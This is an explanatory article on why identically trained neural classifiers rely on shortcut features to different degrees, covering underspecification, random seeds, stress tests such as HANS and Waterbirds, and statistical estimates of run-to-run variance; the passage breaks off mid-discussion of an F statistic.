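# Why identically trained classifiers rely on shortcut features to different degrees

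## What is a shortcut feature, and what differs between two training runs?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cow" to a photograph. Most image and text classifiers are neural networks, mathematical functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and goes through a collection of labelled examples many times. After each small batch, it changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. Developers then test the finished model on examples drawn the same way as the training examples but held back from training. The share it labels correctly is its in-distribution accuracy.

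That figure does not show which input properties the model uses. The core feature is the property the task is about, such as the animal in the picture. A shortcut feature, which many papers call a spurious feature, is an input property that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions that matter. Two models can have the same in-distribution accuracy while one relies mainly on the core feature and the other mainly on a shortcut, even when the same team trained both with the same code and data.

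### Shortcuts in images and in text

Most photographs of cows also show grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes networks that classify such pictures well but fail when the cow stands on a beach. The animal is the core feature, and the grassy background is the shortcut. The paper also reports a toy experiment in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels all fitted the data equally well. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. A test set drawn from the same distribution as the training set could not have distinguished the three rules, and nothing in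 the images indicated that the designers wanted the network to use shape.

The text example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and a model could get this right from word overlap alone, because every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The same rule fails on "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but does not imply that the actor paid the judge. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 examples that supported the overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it in MNLI, a standard training set for the task. All four models they trained on MNLI scored well on its ordinary test set. On new sentence pairs where overlap and similar rules give the wrong answer, accuracy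 was below 10% in most cases, with chance at 50%.

Researchers agree on examples like these more readily than on a formal definition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) finds no unified definition in the field. Some researchers define a shortcut by its failure on data unlike the training data, others by its lack of a causal link to the label, and others by its fragility under small deliberate changes to the input. Li and colleagues define a shortcut relative to a model. One feature is a shortcut compared with another if the model's errors lean towards it on pairs of inputs where the two features conflict. Taken literally, this means the same background could be a shortcut for one model but not for another trained identically. The more common usage separates the property of the data from a model's reliance on it, which makes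 it easier to discuss how reliance varies.

Two other recent definitions differ on whether a spurious feature must add information about the label. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires it to add information during training that the core feature lacks, and to add none in deployment. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) requires only that the relation between the spurious feature and the label change between training and test, while the relation between the core feature and the label stays fixed. If the animal in the photograph always determines the label, grass adds no further information, so it meets only the broader definition. The broader definition is more useful here because identically trained models have the most room to differ when the core feature alone would have sufficed.

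### What a seed controls

A run is one complete training of a model. Runs are identically trained when they share code, data and settings and differ only in their randomness. That randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a routine that expands one starting number, the seed, into a long random-looking sequence. The seed has no meaning of its own. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, tested the common belief that seed 42 works better than others and found no seed with a consistent advantage across 13 language tasks.

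In a typical run the seed fixes

- the initial weights;
- the order in which the training examples arrive, and so which of them share a batch;
- data augmentation, the random cropping or flipping of images that makes a limited collection more varied;
- dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that the model cannot depend too heavily on any one unit.

Code often draws all of these from a single seed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) instead uses separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation, so changing only the order seed gives the network the same augmented images in a different sequence.

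Hardware adds variation that no seed controls. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many units, and the order of the additions can change from one execution to the next. Because computer arithmetic rounds after each addition, a different order can change the last digits of the result. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports a difference of 0.003% in the output of one operation in cuDNN, a widely used library of neural-network routines. A user can switch this behaviour off, but doing so reduces speed by roughly 15%.

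These small differences grow during training. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) describes an experiment that removed every other source of randomness. Repeated runs on ordinary processors agreed on every prediction, but on graphics processors the weights diverged within 100 steps and the finished models disagreed on a significant share of inputs. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) also identifies the graphics processor as a source of randomness beyond initial weights and batch order. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, by contrast, obtained the same network every time once it had fixed its three seeds, presumably because its software used deterministic routines. Whether runs with the same seeds produce the same model therefore depends on the machine and its settings.

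How much runs differ also depends on where they start. Many classifiers are trained in two stages. Pretraining fits a large network to a broad collection of text or images, usually once and at great expense, and fine-tuning continues from those weights on labelled examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained network share nearly all their initial weights, whereas runs from scratch share only the training recipe. In fine-tuning, the seed sets the weights of a small new output layer, the order of examples and the dropout, but all the runs share any leaning towards one feature that pretraining produced. A narrow spread among them therefore gives no information about what a second pretraining would have produced.

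Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained language model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds per task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy averaged 85.05%, and the five runs varied around that average by about a quarter of a point. Yet two runs gave different answers to about one question in twenty, which shows that models with similar accuracy can behave differently. Five seeds is a small sample, and the disagreement is weak evidence about shortcuts, since two models may simply guess differently on hard questions.

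### Structural failure and underspecification

The standard account of why equal scores can hide different models comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a paper that had circulated since 2020 as a preprint of the same title. Write R(f) for the in-distribution risk of a model f, meaning its average loss on data drawn like the training data. Among all the models that a given architecture can represent, let F* be the set whose risk is as low as possible or very nearly so:

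F* = { f : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }, with ε a small tolerance.

A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models from F* that behave differently elsewhere. Held-out testing can't help choose among them, because it estimates R(f), which is nearly the same for all of them. D'Amour and Heller (2021) point out in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* that the returned model's properties may then depend on arbitrary choices such as the seed, the order of the data or the hardware.

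D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from an older concern, a structural mismatch between the training data and the conditions of use. In a structural failure, the shortcut improves in-distribution accuracy, so an effective training procedure will produce a model that uses it, and every run should show the same defect. In an underspecified failure, models can fit the training data equally well with or without the shortcut, so runs may differ.

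A classifier with two weights is enough to show both. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let the core feature and the shortcut also take the values +1 and −1, and let the model compute

score = a × core + b × shortcut,

predicting +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative.

For the structural case, suppose that the core feature matches the label in 80% of training examples, perhaps because the animal is often half hidden, that the shortcut matches it in 90%, and that their errors are independent. The usual logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y × score)), then has a single minimum, at a = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and b = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. Given enough data and training, every run ends close to it, whatever the seed. Since b exceeds a, the model follows the shortcut whenever the two features conflict. It is right 90% of the time in distribution, compared with 80% for the core feature alone. If the shortcut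 matches the label only half the time in a new setting, accuracy drops to 50% in every run, so training more copies and choosing among them would not help. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression models, in which reliance on a spurious feature can lower the in-distribution loss.

Now suppose both features equal the label in every training example. The score is (a + b) × y, so the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. The pairs (a, b) = (2, 1) and (1, 2) both give a score of 3y and a logistic loss of about 0.049 on every example, and they perform identically on any held-out set drawn in the same way. On an input where the features conflict, with core = y and shortcut = −y, the score is (a − b) × y. The model with weights (2, 1) then scores +y and classifies every such input correctly, while the model with weights (1, 2)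 scores −y and gets every one wrong.

The pair of weights that training reaches depends on the initial weights. The loss depends only on a + b, so its slope in a always equals its slope in b. Each step of ordinary gradient descent (which moves weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest) therefore adds the same amount to both weights, and a − b keeps its initial value. A run that begins at (0.6, −0.4) passes through (2, 1), and a run that begins at (−0.4, 0.6) passes through (1, 2). If the seed draws both initial weights from the same distribution, about half of runs will rely more on the core feature and half on the shortcut.

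Real data seldom contain so perfect a tie, but researchers can construct one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) altered three standard benchmarks, including MNLI and the bird-photograph set Waterbirds, so that label and shortcut agreed in every training example. A few exceptions are enough to break the tie in the two-weight model. If the features conflict in one training example in twenty and the core feature is always right, the weights (2, 1) give an average loss of about 0.062 and in-distribution accuracy of 100%, while (1, 2) gives about 0.112 and 95%. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that in a setting of this kind, the max-margin classifier, the linear rule that leaves the widest gap between the classes, puts no weight on the shortcut.

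Larger models can deal with exceptions in other ways, by memorising them or by learning another shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of the 261 MNLI examples that contradict the overlap rule have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could handle about half of them by adding a rule about the word "not". In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model that memorised the exceptions. The core feature always equalled the label. The shortcut agreed with the label in about 90% of the 1,000 training examples, but its scale was ten times as large. The other 298 inputs were noise. The trained model fitted every training example, using the shortcut for the majority and the noise for the exceptions. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time,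 its accuracy was below 40%.

This result fits neither of D'Amour and colleagues' categories well. The best available predictor ignored the shortcut, so the failure was not structural. The failure also did not depend on chance differences between runs, since Puli and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions on scale, noise and the number of exceptions, the max-margin solution that training approaches will rely on the shortcut for almost any sample of the data. Reliance on a shortcut in every run is therefore poor evidence that the best predictor would use it, since the training method alone may favour it. The best-known such preference is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest features that predict the label.

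## How is reliance on a shortcut measured, and when is a difference more than noise?

To find out whether all runs share such a preference or only some do, researchers measure how much each model relies on the shortcut using a stress test, a test set built to reveal which features a model uses. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes three kinds. A stratified test splits the test examples into groups and compares accuracy between them. A shifted test measures accuracy on data collected or processed differently from the training data, such as blurred photographs. A contrastive test modifies an input in a way that should not affect the output and checks whether the output changes.

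### Comparing groups of examples

The simplest measure is accuracy on conflict examples, where the shortcut points to the wrong label. McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of sentence pairs, to test the word-overlap rule. For cases where the rule fails, they wrote five sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The premise does not imply the hypothesis in any of these 5,000 pairs, so a model that always follows the overlap rule scores 0%, and one that guesses scores 50%.

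A model that answers "not implied" to everything would score 100%, however, without understanding any of the sentences. A fair test therefore also needs agreeing examples, for which the shortcut points to the right label. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, combine the two in a measure they call the HEUR score:

HEUR = accuracy on agreeing examples − accuracy on conflict examples.

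A model that always follows the shortcut scores 100 points, and one that ignores it should score about 0. But a model that guesses also scores about 0. To see why, consider a test like HANS, where all agreeing examples have the label "implied" and all conflict examples have the label "not implied". Let h be the share of agreeing examples that the model labels "implied", and f the share of conflict examples that it labels "implied". The two accuracies are h and 1 − f, and HEUR is the difference between them, h + f − 1. The score rises with every answer of "implied", right or wrong, so it measures how strongly the model leans towards that answer when words overlap. The average of the two accuracies, (h + 1 − f)/2, measures how well the model tells the two kinds of pair apart.

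Bandel and colleagues trained the smaller version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on MNLI. After one pass through the data, it scored 97.3% on agreeing examples and 3.6% on conflict examples. After six passes, it scored 62.0% and 43.5%. The average of the two accuracies rose only from about 50% to about 53%, even though HEUR, the difference between them, fell from 93.7 to 18.5. The change came mostly from the model answering "implied" less often. Reporting both accuracies is therefore safer than reporting only their difference.

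Work on image shortcuts more often reports worst-group accuracy. Each combination of a label y and a shortcut value s defines a group, and the measure is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over (y, s) of the accuracy on examples with label y and shortcut value s.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) released Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, with scripts for changing its backgrounds and group sizes. The set has four groups, and *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) explains that landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority. Average accuracy can hide failure in such groups. If 95% of test examples agree with the shortcut, a model that gets 98% of those right but only 60% of the conflict examples right still averages 96.1%. Papers therefore still report worst-group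 accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports it alongside average accuracy, and uses worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training.

The minimum accuracy across groups tends to be an underestimate, because it picks out whichever estimate happened to come out low, and the smallest groups give the noisiest estimates. Suppose two groups have the same true accuracy, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2 points. The lower estimate will then be about 1.1 points below the true accuracy on average. A high score may also depend on which examples are in the group. The same 2025 paper found that one earlier method's performance dropped by about 34.7% when the composition of the minority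 group changed.

### Changing the input

Ordinary photographs seldom set an object's shape against its texture, so researchers create cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface of another. An image might show the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. There is a label for each cue, and the usual measure is the share of decisions that follow shape:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

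This formula leaves out images that the model labels as neither object. A model that labels 300 of 1,000 such images "cat" and another 300 "elephant" has a shape share of 50%. So does a model that assigns each of those labels to only 30 images and labels the other 940 as something else, though it rarely identifies either object. The number of images used to calculate the share therefore matters as much as the share itself.

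A contrastive test can isolate a shortcut more directly. For each input x, the researcher makes a copy x′ in which only the shortcut differs, for instance the same bird on a different background. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the model gives x and x′ different labels. Researchers can compute it without knowing the correct labels, and they can attribute the flips to the shortcut if the edit changed nothing else. This can be hard to ensure, since a pasted background may leave visible edges around the bird.

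Measures based only on predicted labels can miss partial reliance. In the two-weight model of the previous section, the weights (2, 1) classify every conflict example correctly, so HEUR and the flip rate are both zero. Reversing the shortcut still lowers the score for the correct label from 3 to 1, so the model does use the shortcut. It would make mistakes if the core feature became weaker, as when the animal is half hidden. A contrastive test on scores detects this reliance by measuring the drop, which equals 2b. The drop is 2 for the weights (2, 1) and 4 for the weights (1, 2).

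D'Amour and colleagues used such a test on models that rate how similar two sentences are. They took the rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" and subtracted the rating for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". If a model does not associate the profession with a gender, the expected difference is zero.

### How much would runs differ by chance?

Suppose one run gets 28% of the conflict examples right and another gets 29%. To tell whether the difference is more than noise, we need to know how much accuracy would vary between runs that were equally good. Jordan (2023) estimates this variation with a model of independent errors in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, the study that gave initial weights, data order and augmentation separate seeds.

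Let p be the share of all possible runs that classify a particular test example correctly. The model treats each run's answer to that example as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with probability p. It also assumes that success on one example does not affect a run's chances on any other, beyond what their separate values of p imply. A single toss has variance p(1 − p), where variance is the square of the standard deviation. The variances of independent tosses add up, and since accuracy is the number of successes divided by the number of examples n,

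variance of accuracy between runs = (1/n²) × sum of p(1 − p) over the n examples.

Examples that every run gets right or every run gets wrong add nothing to the sum, and those that half the runs get right add the most. For a given mean accuracy m, the sum is largest when all examples are equally hard, so the standard deviation is at most √(m(1 − m)/n). This bound is useful when a paper reports only the mean accuracy and the size of the test set.

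Two runs are enough for a tighter estimate. The probability that exactly one of them is right on a given example is 2p(1 − p), twice the example's term in the sum. So if exactly one run is right on a share d of the examples, and errors are independent, the standard deviation is about √(d/(2n)). With 10,000 test examples and d = 5%, that is 0.16 percentage points.

For tasks with two labels, Jordan shows that the error rate can replace d if the runs are calibrated as a group. Calibration means that among inputs which, say, 30% of runs label "cat", 30% are cats. The resulting formula predicted the variation in 511 two-label tasks almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The formula does not apply to a set of conflict examples like the one in HANS, because every pair there has the same label however many runs give the other answer, so the runs are not calibrated on that set.

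### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

Jordan tested the independent-error model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. He trained the same network 60,000 times, for 64 passes through the data each time. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. The standard deviation was 0.149 points, compared with the 0.145 expected if errors were independent. The prediction also held for pairs of images. In one pair, 36.2% of runs classified the first image correctly and 60.7% classified the second correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by 2 points or more.

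If errors are independent, a run that does well on one set of images has no advantage on another. Jordan checked this by splitting the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run of all was no better than average there. Training many copies and keeping the one with the highest test score would therefore have barely improved accuracy on new images.

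He also estimated how much the runs differed in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of images from the same source. He subtracted the variance that independent errors would produce from the observed variance, then multiplied the result by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of test images. This last correction is negligible for large test sets. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.033 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.034 for 1,000 runs on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

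These results depend on adequate training. After only four passes through CIFAR-10, runs that did well on one half of the test set also tended to do well on the other, and true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.52 points across runs. Fine-tuning can also be unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and estimated a standard deviation of true accuracy of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, so keeping the best of several runs of the larger model would improve true accuracy.

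Within those limits, the variation is largely harmless to anyone who uses a model on data like its training data. That conclusion does not extend to other conditions. Jordan tested his 1,000 ImageNet runs on other image collections and estimated the standard deviation of true accuracy on each:

| Test set | How it relates to the training images | Standard deviation of true accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
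| ImageNet validation set | same source | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | new sample meant to match | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | familiar objects in varied settings and positions | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | shifted, with many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 0.257 |

Among 50 runs, at least two should typically differ by more than a percentage point in accuracy on sketches. Across runs, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet (R² = 0.001) and only weakly related to accuracy on ImageNet-R (R² = 0.14). This suggests that runs differ in particular features more than in overall robustness. Jordan does not explain the link between distribution shift and variance between runs.

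Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, repeated the split-half test for a different property, certified robustness, which is the share of test inputs for which a program can prove that no pixel change within a set limit would alter the model's label. They trained ten networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten on images of the surface of Mars with or without frost. At one limit, certified robustness on MNIST averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points, partly because they stopped training each network once it reached a fixed test accuracy.

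Le and Cao checked 100 inputs per network and compared results on the first 50 with results on the last 50. On MNIST the correlation between the halves was at least 0.97, so networks that did well on one half nearly always did well on the other. On the Mars images it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the size of the pixel change, and they concluded that a seed that does well on some inputs cannot be relied on to do well on others. Noise may explain much of the difference between the datasets. With 100 inputs, independent errors can produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points across networks. The standard deviation on MNIST was far higher, but most of those on the Mars images were between 4.9 and 6.3 points. Noise may therefore account for much of the variation on the Mars images, which would weaken the correlation between halves. Ten networks are also too few to estimate a correlation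 precisely.

### Three criteria for a real difference

Jordan uses different methods from D'Amour and colleagues but reaches compatible results. To decide whether a difference on a stress test is a sign of underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues ask how large the variation is, whether in-distribution accuracy predicts it, and whether it reflects systematic differences between the models.

The variation between runs on a stress test can be judged against their variation on the ordinary test set or against the differences between competing architectures. Rank correlation measures how well ordinary accuracy predicts stress-test accuracy by comparing the order of the runs on the two tests. If the runs with the highest ordinary accuracy also did best on the stress test, a developer could use ordinary accuracy to choose a good model, and the models would not be equivalent. Among 50 runs of ResNet-50,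 a standard image classifier, the rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on ObjectNet was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.47.

Jordan's estimates show why such correlations are hard to interpret. Across his runs, accuracy on the ImageNet validation set had an observed standard deviation of 0.118 points, but he estimated the standard deviation of true accuracy at only 0.034. Most of the differences in ordinary accuracy were therefore noise. Even if true accuracy determined the stress-test result exactly, the observed correlation would be only about 0.29. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that true accuracy and robustness are unrelated, though it does mean that a developer cannot use ordinary accuracy to pick the more robust run.

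D'Amour and colleagues use a permutation test to look for systematic differences between runs. It compares the observed variation in accuracy with the variation that would occur if errors were spread randomly among the runs. The results form a table with a row for each run and a column for each test image, and each cell records whether that run classified that image correctly. If no run is better than another, chance determines which runs made the errors in a given column. Shuffling the entries within each column preserves each image's error rate but removes any tendency of one run to make more errors than the rest. After each shuffle, the researcher recomputes the variance of accuracy across rows. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which that variance is at least as large as in the real table. Because shuffling also breaks any link between images, this is in effect a test of Jordan's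 independent-error model.

For the 50 ResNet-50 runs, the p-value was 0.203 on the ordinary ImageNet test set and 0.002 on ObjectNet. The variation between runs was thus compatible with chance on ImageNet but not on ObjectNet, where it was still small, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. A permutation test with enough images can detect differences too small to matter in practice, so their size must be judged separately.

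A second version of the test deals with small groups. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to identify skin conditions and found that accuracy varied more between models on some skin types than overall. Accuracy varies more in small groups even by chance, so the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels across the test images to create random groups of the same sizes for comparison. The p-value was 0.03 for type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by its response to sunlight, and at least 0.29 for the three other types tested. This is weak evidence, because four independent tests would have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value that low if there were no real difference. The researchers describe the result as exploratory.

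### The calculation for 100 BERT runs

The independent-error ceiling gives a much clearer answer for the 5,000 conflict examples in HANS. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times and found a mean accuracy of 28% on these examples. If errors were independent, the standard deviation could be no more than

√(0.28 × 0.72 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0063, or about 0.6 points.

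Nearly all runs would then fall between 26% and 30%. The actual standard deviation was 12 points, and accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Subtracting the variance due to chance, as Jordan does, leaves the standard deviation at 12 points after rounding.

Another possible explanation is that some runs simply answered "not implied" more often, as Bandel and colleagues' longer-trained model did. That would also have lowered their accuracy on the agreeing examples, but accuracy there averaged 96% with a standard deviation of only 1 point, so the better runs were better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

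The other possibility is that the templates exaggerate the variation. The 1,000 pairs from one template differ only in their words, so a run that misclassifies one will probably misclassify most of the others, and the 5,000 examples are less informative than 5,000 independent ones would be. But if runs differed only in how they handled individual templates, high scores on some would often offset low scores on others. The standard deviations for the five templates were 17, 18, 14, 15 and 1 points. Overall accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 6 points if results on different templates were unrelated, and 13 if they were perfectly correlated. The observed 12 points imply an average correlation between templates of roughly 0.8. Runs that did better on one sentence structure therefore tended to do better on the others, as expected if they differed in their general reliance on word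 overlap.

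## How much do identically trained text classifiers differ?

The 12-point standard deviation among the 100 BERT runs combines results from five kinds of sentence pair. The runs differed widely on some kinds, but they all failed similarly on one.

### MNLI and HANS

MNLI labels each pair of sentences by whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". A premise that someone lives in Carrollton is neutral toward the hypothesis that they have a house there, because they may or may not have one. HANS has only two labels, so researchers count both "contradiction" and "neutral" as "not implied" when they score a model on it.

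HANS tests three rules that a model could pick up from MNLI, which its creators call heuristics. Each rule is a narrower version of the one above it in this table:

| Heuristic | What a premise supposedly implies | A pair for which the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" |
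| Subsequence | any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" |

For each heuristic, five templates produce pairs where it gives the right answer and five produce pairs where it gives the wrong one, for 30,000 pairs in total.

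### One hundred runs from one checkpoint

McCoy and colleagues started every run from the same pretrained weights and trained for three passes through MNLI. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the small output layer and in the order of the training examples.

On 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of pairs. At that level of agreement, independent errors would give accuracy a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points, and 100 runs would typically span about 0.9 points, only slightly less than the observed 1.2. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 pairs and all were wrong on 526. Some of those 526 pairs have doubtful labels. Others have high word overlap but no entailment, which suggests that every run relied on overlap to some extent even on the ordinary test.

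On HANS, the runs averaged between 96% and 99% when the heuristics gave the right answer. When the heuristics gave the wrong answer, average accuracy was even lower for subsequence (5%) and constituent (13%) than for lexical overlap. The range of 5% to 55% on lexical-overlap conflict pairs was the widest, and the five templates behind it behaved very differently:

| Template | Example (the first sentence does not imply the second) | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
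|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" / "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | "The actors saw the author who the judge advised" / "The author saw the judge" | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the athlete and the judge" / "The athlete saw the judge" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
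| Passive | "The student was stopped by the doctor" / "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The worst run on swapped subjects and objects got essentially every pair wrong, while the best got two thirds right. No run got more than 4% right on passives. HANS also contains passive pairs whose premise does imply the hypothesis, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". Every run scored at least 99% on those. All 100 models therefore answered "implied" to nearly every passive pair, whether or not the premise implied the hypothesis.

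Results for the other two heuristics are similarly mixed. No run got more than 3% right on pairs like "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" and "The athletes saw the author". But accuracy ranged from 14% to 70% on conflict pairs whose second sentence states as fact a clause that follows a word such as "unless" in the first. The average over all constituent templates obscures this range because the runs failed almost completely on some of the other templates.

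So the runs shared some shortcuts and differed in others. The shared failures could have occurred because the shortcuts help on MNLI, because the training method favours them for some other reason, or because the pretrained weights were already biased towards them. A single checkpoint is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

To explain the differences, McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit MNLI about equally well, so the initial weights and the order of examples determine which one a run reaches. Later researchers examined this idea by comparing the loss basins of the same 100 models. Similar variation had already appeared on artificial tasks. In one 2018 experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, 50 models consistently scored above 99% on examples like their training data, but their accuracy on one new test ranged from near 0% to over 90%. However, researchers made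 such tasks ambiguous on purpose by leaving certain examples out of the training sets, while MNLI was not designed to be ambiguous.

### Other models and other tests

In a concurrent paper, *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) covered more models and more stress tests with fewer runs. They trained eight models ten times each on MNLI combined with SNLI, an older inference dataset. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation for four of them. ESIM predates BERT, and RoBERTa is a version of BERT pretrained on about ten times as much data. In the numerical test, models judge whether statements about quantities follow from one another.

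| Model | MNLI | HANS, all pairs | Numerical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 77.38 ± 0.32 | 49.89 ± 0.15 | 21.02 ± 1.00 |
| BERT-base | 84.72 ± 0.24 | 62.31 ± 1.51 | 39.02 ± 3.76 |
| BERT-large | 86.62 ± 0.17 | 72.42 ± 1.78 | 49.56 ± 4.20 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.04 ± 0.17 | 75.90 ± 0.99 | 61.27 ± 5.25 |

ESIM's runs all scored almost exactly 50% on HANS, as a model would by labeling every pair "implied", so they were probably alike because they all followed the heuristics. The pretrained models sometimes did not follow the heuristics, and their runs differed more. Better models were not reliably more stable, since RoBERTa-large varied less than BERT-large on HANS but more on numerical reasoning.

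Zhou and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.5 points on HANS, which is compatible with the 12 points that McCoy and colleagues found on lexical-overlap conflict pairs. Zhou and colleagues averaged over all 30,000 HANS pairs, and only a sixth of those are lexical-overlap conflict pairs. A standard deviation of 12 points on that sixth would by itself contribute only 2 points to the standard deviation of the overall score. A single HANS score can therefore hide most of the variation.

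Zhou and colleagues also split the variance between runs into two parts. The first is the variance that Jordan's independent-error model predicts. The second measures whether runs that get one example right also tend to get others right. For n test examples, it equals

(2/n²) × sum of the covariances of all pairs of examples.

For BERT-base on MNLI, independent errors alone would give a standard deviation of 0.18 points, compared with the observed 0.24. On HANS, they would give 0.10 points, compared with the observed 1.51, so they account for less than 1% of the variance there.

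Zhou and colleagues attribute the covariance to the way people build stress tests. Pairs from one template share their structure and much of their vocabulary, so a model tends to get them right or wrong together. Scores on test sets drawn from natural text varied much less between runs, and the researchers recommend more diverse stress tests. But the instability may be more than an artefact of templates. We should also expect high covariance if runs follow different rules, because a model that follows a rule will treat similar sentences alike. A more varied test would dilute those differences in the average score without making the models more alike. And in the runs of McCoy and colleagues, success on one template was associated with success on others, which similarity within a template cannot explain.

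Another possibility is that the runs differed mainly because training stopped at a good moment for some and a bad moment for others. Zhou and colleagues saved a checkpoint of each model every 500 steps and found that scores on numerical reasoning could change dramatically from one checkpoint to the next. To test how much this mattered, they split each stress test 80/20, picked the checkpoint from each BERT-base run that did best on the larger part, and scored it on the smaller part. Compared with picking checkpoints by MNLI accuracy, this raised mean accuracy on HANS from 61.6% to 64.3% but lowered the standard deviation only from 1.57 to 1.51 points. The standard deviation fell from 3.49 to 2.64 on numerical reasoning and rose from 0.88 to 2.70 on a stress test for word overlap. Stopping time therefore explains at most some of the variation.

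### Repeating the pretraining

McCoy and colleagues expected that runs might differ even more if pretraining were repeated too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports the first test of this for inference models. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large (340 million weights) five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each checkpoint 20 times on MNLI. Accuracy across the 100 resulting models ranged from 83.4% to 84.4% on MNLI pairs from genres in the training data, and from 83.8% to 84.7% on pairs from other genres.

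They then tested the models on HANS and on a suite of altered MNLI pairs from 2018. Some of the alterations add spelling mistakes, and others add empty phrases such as "and true is true". To see whether the pretraining seed mattered, they used the F statistic, which compares the variance between pretrainings with the variance within them. (The captions of two tables in the paper turn this ratio upside down, but the main text has it right.) The p-values match the usual form of the statistic for five groups of 20 runs:

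F = 20 × variance of the five group averages / average variance within a group.

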